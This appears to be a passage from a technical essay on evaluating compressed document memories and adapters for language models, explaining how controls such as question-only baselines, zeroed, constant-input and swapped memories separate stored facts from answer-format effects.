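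Scoring rules can make a change in the form of an answer look like a gain in knowledge. Many studies use F1, which combines the share of the response's words that match the accepted answer with the share of the accepted answer's words that appear in the response. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a news story in which Tamar Braxton fractures her nose. A model with the article in its prompt answered "her nose, as she fractured it and lost some teeth" and scored 0.33. A model that instead used a memory trained on the article answered "her nose" and scored 1. When Tang and colleagues counted how often a response contained the right answer, such memories no longer consistently beat supplying the text.

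### What the questions give away

The oldest way to check whether a gain comes from the document is to remove the document and keep the question. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained some reading models on scrambled passages, so that only the question could help, and others on passages paired with random questions, so that only the passage could help. On one task from bAbI, a set of short artificial stories, the question-only model scored 91% and the full model 93%. On two other bAbI tasks, the passage-only model matched the full model, with 94% and 100%.

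A passage-only model never sees the real question, so it can succeed only if the passage largely determines the answer. A test whose passages do this can't distinguish a model that prepared one answer from a model that prepared for the whole task. SQuAD, a set of questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs, has much less of this problem. The full model had an F1 score of 79.1, compared with 14.8 for the passage-only model and 4.0 for the question-only model.

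The same check still finds weak tests. In *EpiQAL* (2026), an epidemiology benchmark, average exact-match accuracy on factual questions fell from 0.78 to 0.12 without the passage. It fell less on the other two parts because the answer options revealed part of the answer.

*Where Should a Document Live* (2026) uses a question-only baseline to measure what a model already knows from its original training. That baseline leaves out what the model learns about answering during memory training. The difference between the memory's score and the baseline therefore reflects both facts from the document and practice at the task.

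### Three measures of a memory

Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compressed Memory*, separate these with three measures. Each compares a model that has its normal, intact memory with something else:

- **Dependence:** *D* = loss with the memory set to zero − loss with the memory intact
- **Utility:** *U* = loss of a model trained without the memory − loss with the memory intact
- **Content benefit:** *C* = loss of a model trained with a constant input − loss with the memory intact

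For scores such as F1, where higher is better, the subtraction runs the other way, so a positive number always favours the intact memory.

To measure *D*, the experimenter replaces a finished model's memory vectors with zeros. *U* requires training a separate model on the same task. *C* is the counterpart of the random-weights control for a probe. It requires training the same kind of memory, but with one input, such as the average over the training documents, in place of every document. The resulting memory can help the model answer in the right form, but it can't carry facts about the current document.

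Suppose that several models have to answer "70" when asked how many more crates the warehouse shipped in April:

| Model | Probability of "70" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the memory, memory intact | 10% | 2.30 |
| The same model, memory set to zero | 2% | 3.91 |
| Trained without the memory | 20% | 1.61 |
| Trained with a constant input | 10% | 2.30 |

Here *D* is 1.61, *U* is −0.69 and *C* is 0. The report's contents contributed nothing, since the constant does just as well as the real memory. Zeroing the memory makes the right answer five times less probable because the model had learned to answer with some vector in place, and a vector of zeros was unlike anything in its training. A model that never had the memory gives the right answer twice the probability that this model gives it with the memory intact.

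### Nine systems

Oh and colleagues measured *D* and *U* for nine existing memory systems on two tasks. One was to predict a value that a generated story had assigned earlier, and the other was to predict words that recur in books. The comparison models saw only the recent text. These are the results on the stories:

| System | Loss with memory intact | Loss of model trained without it | *D* | *U* |
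|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 2.46 | 1.85 | +6.48 | −0.61 |
| H2O | 2.07 | 1.85 | +7.69 | −0.22 |
| xRAG | 3.21 | 2.28 | +6.79 | −0.93 |
| LoCoCo | 3.65 | 2.23 | +6.37 | −1.41 |
| The other five | 0.03 to 0.08 | 1.87 to 2.24 | +7.77 to +9.91 | +1.80 to +2.19 |

Zeroing the memory did great damage in all nine models, but even with the memory intact, four of them predicted worse than the models trained without it. Judged by *D* alone, these four look nearly as good as the five that succeeded.

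Hiding the passage that supported the answer hurt two of the four, H2O and xRAG, more than hiding an equally long passage elsewhere. This test shows that a model is sensitive to the evidence, but not that it gains from having the memory.

None of the four did the task well. Judging by their losses, they typically gave the correct token a probability of 3 to 13%, compared with 92 to 97% for the other five. *D* and *U* may therefore disagree because these models failed to learn the task. Training was also unequal. For StreamingLLM and H2O, the version with memory received 24 updates on the stories, while the comparison model received 759. On the books, H2O beat its comparison model by 4.56, while one of the five successful systems lost to its own by 3.58. The sign of *U* therefore depends on the system, the task and the training.

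A more controlled experiment has the same weakness. Oh and colleagues added the same memory design to six models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and let each read only nearby text directly, so that the earlier values could reach the answer only through the memory. In all six, *D* was positive and *U* negative. But on a rechecked sample, the version based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was right only 14.8% of the time, while a rule that used only how common each value was in training scored 18.6%. In a further comparison with shared starting weights and an equal search for good settings, the pattern of positive *D* and negative *U* did not clearly reappear.

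A positive *U* can mislead too. In another experiment on the stories, the researchers trained three versions of the same Llama model, either on every token or only on the tokens that contain the answers. The figures are losses on the answers in new stories:

| Training | No memory | Document memory | Constant input |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every token | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.31 |
| On answers only | 3.27 | 2.49 | 2.46 |

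Training only on answers raised *U* from about zero to 0.78, but both models had become worse, and *U* rose because the model without memory deteriorated more than the model with document memory. The constant input gave just as large an advantage, and *C* was −0.04, too close to zero to distinguish from chance. Guessing evenly among the permitted values would have given a loss of 1.89, lower than the loss of any of these models.

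### How far a constant can go

The clearest evidence that document content helps comes from QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers. Oh and colleagues used xRAG, which compresses a passage into a single vector that the answering model receives in place of the text. They supplied the passages containing the evidence for each answer and trained only the projector, which produces the vector. The F1 scores are for 979 test questions, and those for trained projectors are averages over ten training runs.

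| What the answering model has besides the question | F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.60 |
| Memory set to zero | 6.82 |
| Memory trained on a constant | 12.54 |
| Memory trained on documents, but holding another paper | 7.09 |
| Memory trained on documents, holding the right passages | 19.98 |
| The passages as text | 29.57 |

The direct comparison of document and constant favours the document by 7.43 points, with a 95% interval of 6.15 to 8.75. This is *C*, and it is well above zero. But zeroing the constant also cost 5.73 points, although the constant held no facts about any of the papers. The loss from zeroing the document memory therefore has two parts:

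*D* for the document memory = *C* + *D* for the constant

13.16 = 7.43 + 5.73

The equation holds here because training didn't change the answering model, so zeroing leaves the same model in both cases. It doesn't hold when the answering model is also trained. It also doesn't make 5.73 points the exact contribution of format, because a projector that always receives the same input can learn less than one that receives documents.

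Reports of how much information a memory "recovers" have the same problem. They often place the memory's score on a scale from no document (0%) to the full text (100%). On that scale the document memory scores 58%, but the constant scores 26% even though it contains nothing from the document.

The researchers also trained the answering model while leaving the stored vectors unchanged. It reached an F1 of 21.21 when trained with vectors from the right passages, 13.73 with vectors from other papers, and 13.27 with no passages. The first two models received the right vectors in the test, so the 7.48-point gap comes from what they had learned to do with a vector. Training without any document roughly doubled the score from 6.60, a gain that would have been attributed to the memory if the only baseline were an untrained model given just the question. A model trained with the passages as text scored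 62.54, so even the best of these memories gave the model only a small part of what it could use from the passages.

Few researchers run the constant-input control. Oh and colleagues used AI tools to help select and review 19 papers on learned compression, and found no clear case of it. Other methods, including Cartridges, also teach a style of answering by training on practice questions, so part of their advantage over having no document could come from that style.

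### Memories from the wrong document

Swapping is cheaper than training a constant-input model, because the experimenter only has to give a finished model the memory of some other document. Oh and colleagues tried this with the published version of xRAG on 11,313 questions from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions:

| What the model has besides the question | F1 | Responses containing an accepted answer |
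|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.38 | 57.0% |
| Memory of another question's passage | 24.78 | 56.5% |
| Memory of the passage retrieved for the question | 29.88 | 65.7% |
| The retrieved passage as text | 21.86 | 65.9% |

A passage from another question raised F1 by 5.40 points, but the model did not give the right answer measurably more often. Its responses were shorter, which probably explains some of the rise, although the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length. The memory of a wrong passage even scored higher on F1 than the text of the right one. The share of responses with an accepted answer ranks the conditions more sensibly, and on that measure the right passage beat the wrong ones by 9.28 points.

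On two other question sets, the right passage again produced more correct answers than the wrong ones. On WebQuestions, one of the two, the wrong passages also did better than no passage, by 3.99 points. Some of the wrong passages may have contained useful facts, since the researchers chose them without checking for answers.

Ordinary software settings can affect scores more than any of these differences do. When the model answered one question at a time instead of four, its F1 with no document was 43.54, higher than any score in the table. With four at a time, the program kept generating until all four responses had finished, which may have added unneeded words to those that finished early.

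A swap also measures something different from *C*. On QASPER, giving a trained memory another paper's passages lowered the score by 12.88 points, much more than the 7.43-point advantage over a constant. The drop is larger because a model that has learned to rely on its memory does badly with the wrong one. Its size also depends on training. Before the researchers trained the answering model, the right memory scored 14.21 and another paper's scored 10.90. After training, they scored 21.29 and 7.15.

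Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Reading*, separated reading skill from stored facts by swapping adapters, which are small sets of additions to a model's weights. They trained one adapter for each of 150 Wikipedia articles, using the article and eight questions with answers. When the prompt included the article, an adapter trained on a different article gave 82% of the improvement that the matching adapter gave. When the model had to fill in a blank in a sentence about the article without seeing the article, the mismatched adapter gave 2%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

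So with the text available, these adapters mostly taught the model how to extract an answer from a passage. The right adapters also held some facts, since they raised recall on the blanks by 0.094 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tests used one model, which had probably seen the Wikipedia articles before, so part of that gain may come from making old knowledge easier to recall.

Tang and colleagues made a similar comparison with a single general adapter, trained on 400 question-and-answer examples from many documents. On one set of questions that need several facts, the general adapter raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 14.0% to 24.7%, while adapters made for the relevant documents reached 18.3%. With a larger Qwen model and another question set, the general adapter made no difference, while the document adapters raised accuracy from 20.3% to 32.3%.

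They also tested a method in which a network generates an adapter directly from each document. The adapters for unrelated passages were almost as alike as those for passages from the same article, so the method had, in effect, unintentionally become a constant input. On news stories published after the models' training, the adapters did no better than using no document.

### Ready answers pass these controls

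These controls remove the part of a gain that a model could achieve without the document, but they don't show in what form the memory stores the information behind the rest.

In the story about Ann, Ben and Cara, a memory that holds only 23 and 11 scores 80% on the usual mix of questions. If a constant memory scores 5% by giving totals that are common in such stories, *C* is 75 points. Zeroing the memory destroys the score, and swapping in the memory of another story produces that story's total. Every control correctly shows that the gain comes from the document, since 23 and 11 are facts about Ann, Ben and Cara, but the memory still can't give what the total would be if Ann had 5 instead.

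The same doubt applies to real memories. In *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on long stories and patient records, then tested them with the text removed. Adapters trained on generated questions and answers raised a word-overlap score by 13 to 21 points out of 100, while adapters trained on the raw text scored close to the model with no document. Showing the source text beside each practice question made the adapters much weaker, presumably because the model could read the answer instead of storing it. Practice with the question format therefore can't explain the whole gain. The adapters may have stored prepared answers, or the varied questions may have made facts easier to retrieve, as with the invented biographies.

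Pulici and colleagues trained one group of adapters on the eight questions and answers without the article, so these adapters saw true statements from the document only as answers. On four new questions, answered without the article, they scored an F1 of 0.426, above both the unadapted model (0.320) and the adapters trained with the article (0.399). On the fill-in-the-blank sentences, which tested the same kind of new fact in a form the adapters hadn't practised, their recall was 0.132 below the unadapted model's. Their higher F1 on the ordinary questions came from answering in the right style, and it placed them above adapters that had stored more of the text.

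An experimenter can detect a stored answer by asking for the same fact in several forms, as in the test protocol for practice questions, and measuring *C* separately for each form. *Bidirectional LMs are Better Knowledge Memorizers?* (2025) tests each trained fact with a reworded question, and then with a question about a different aspect of the fact. If the model can answer every form with the text in context, but *C* is large only for the practised and reworded questions, the memory probably holds the fact as an answer to one question.
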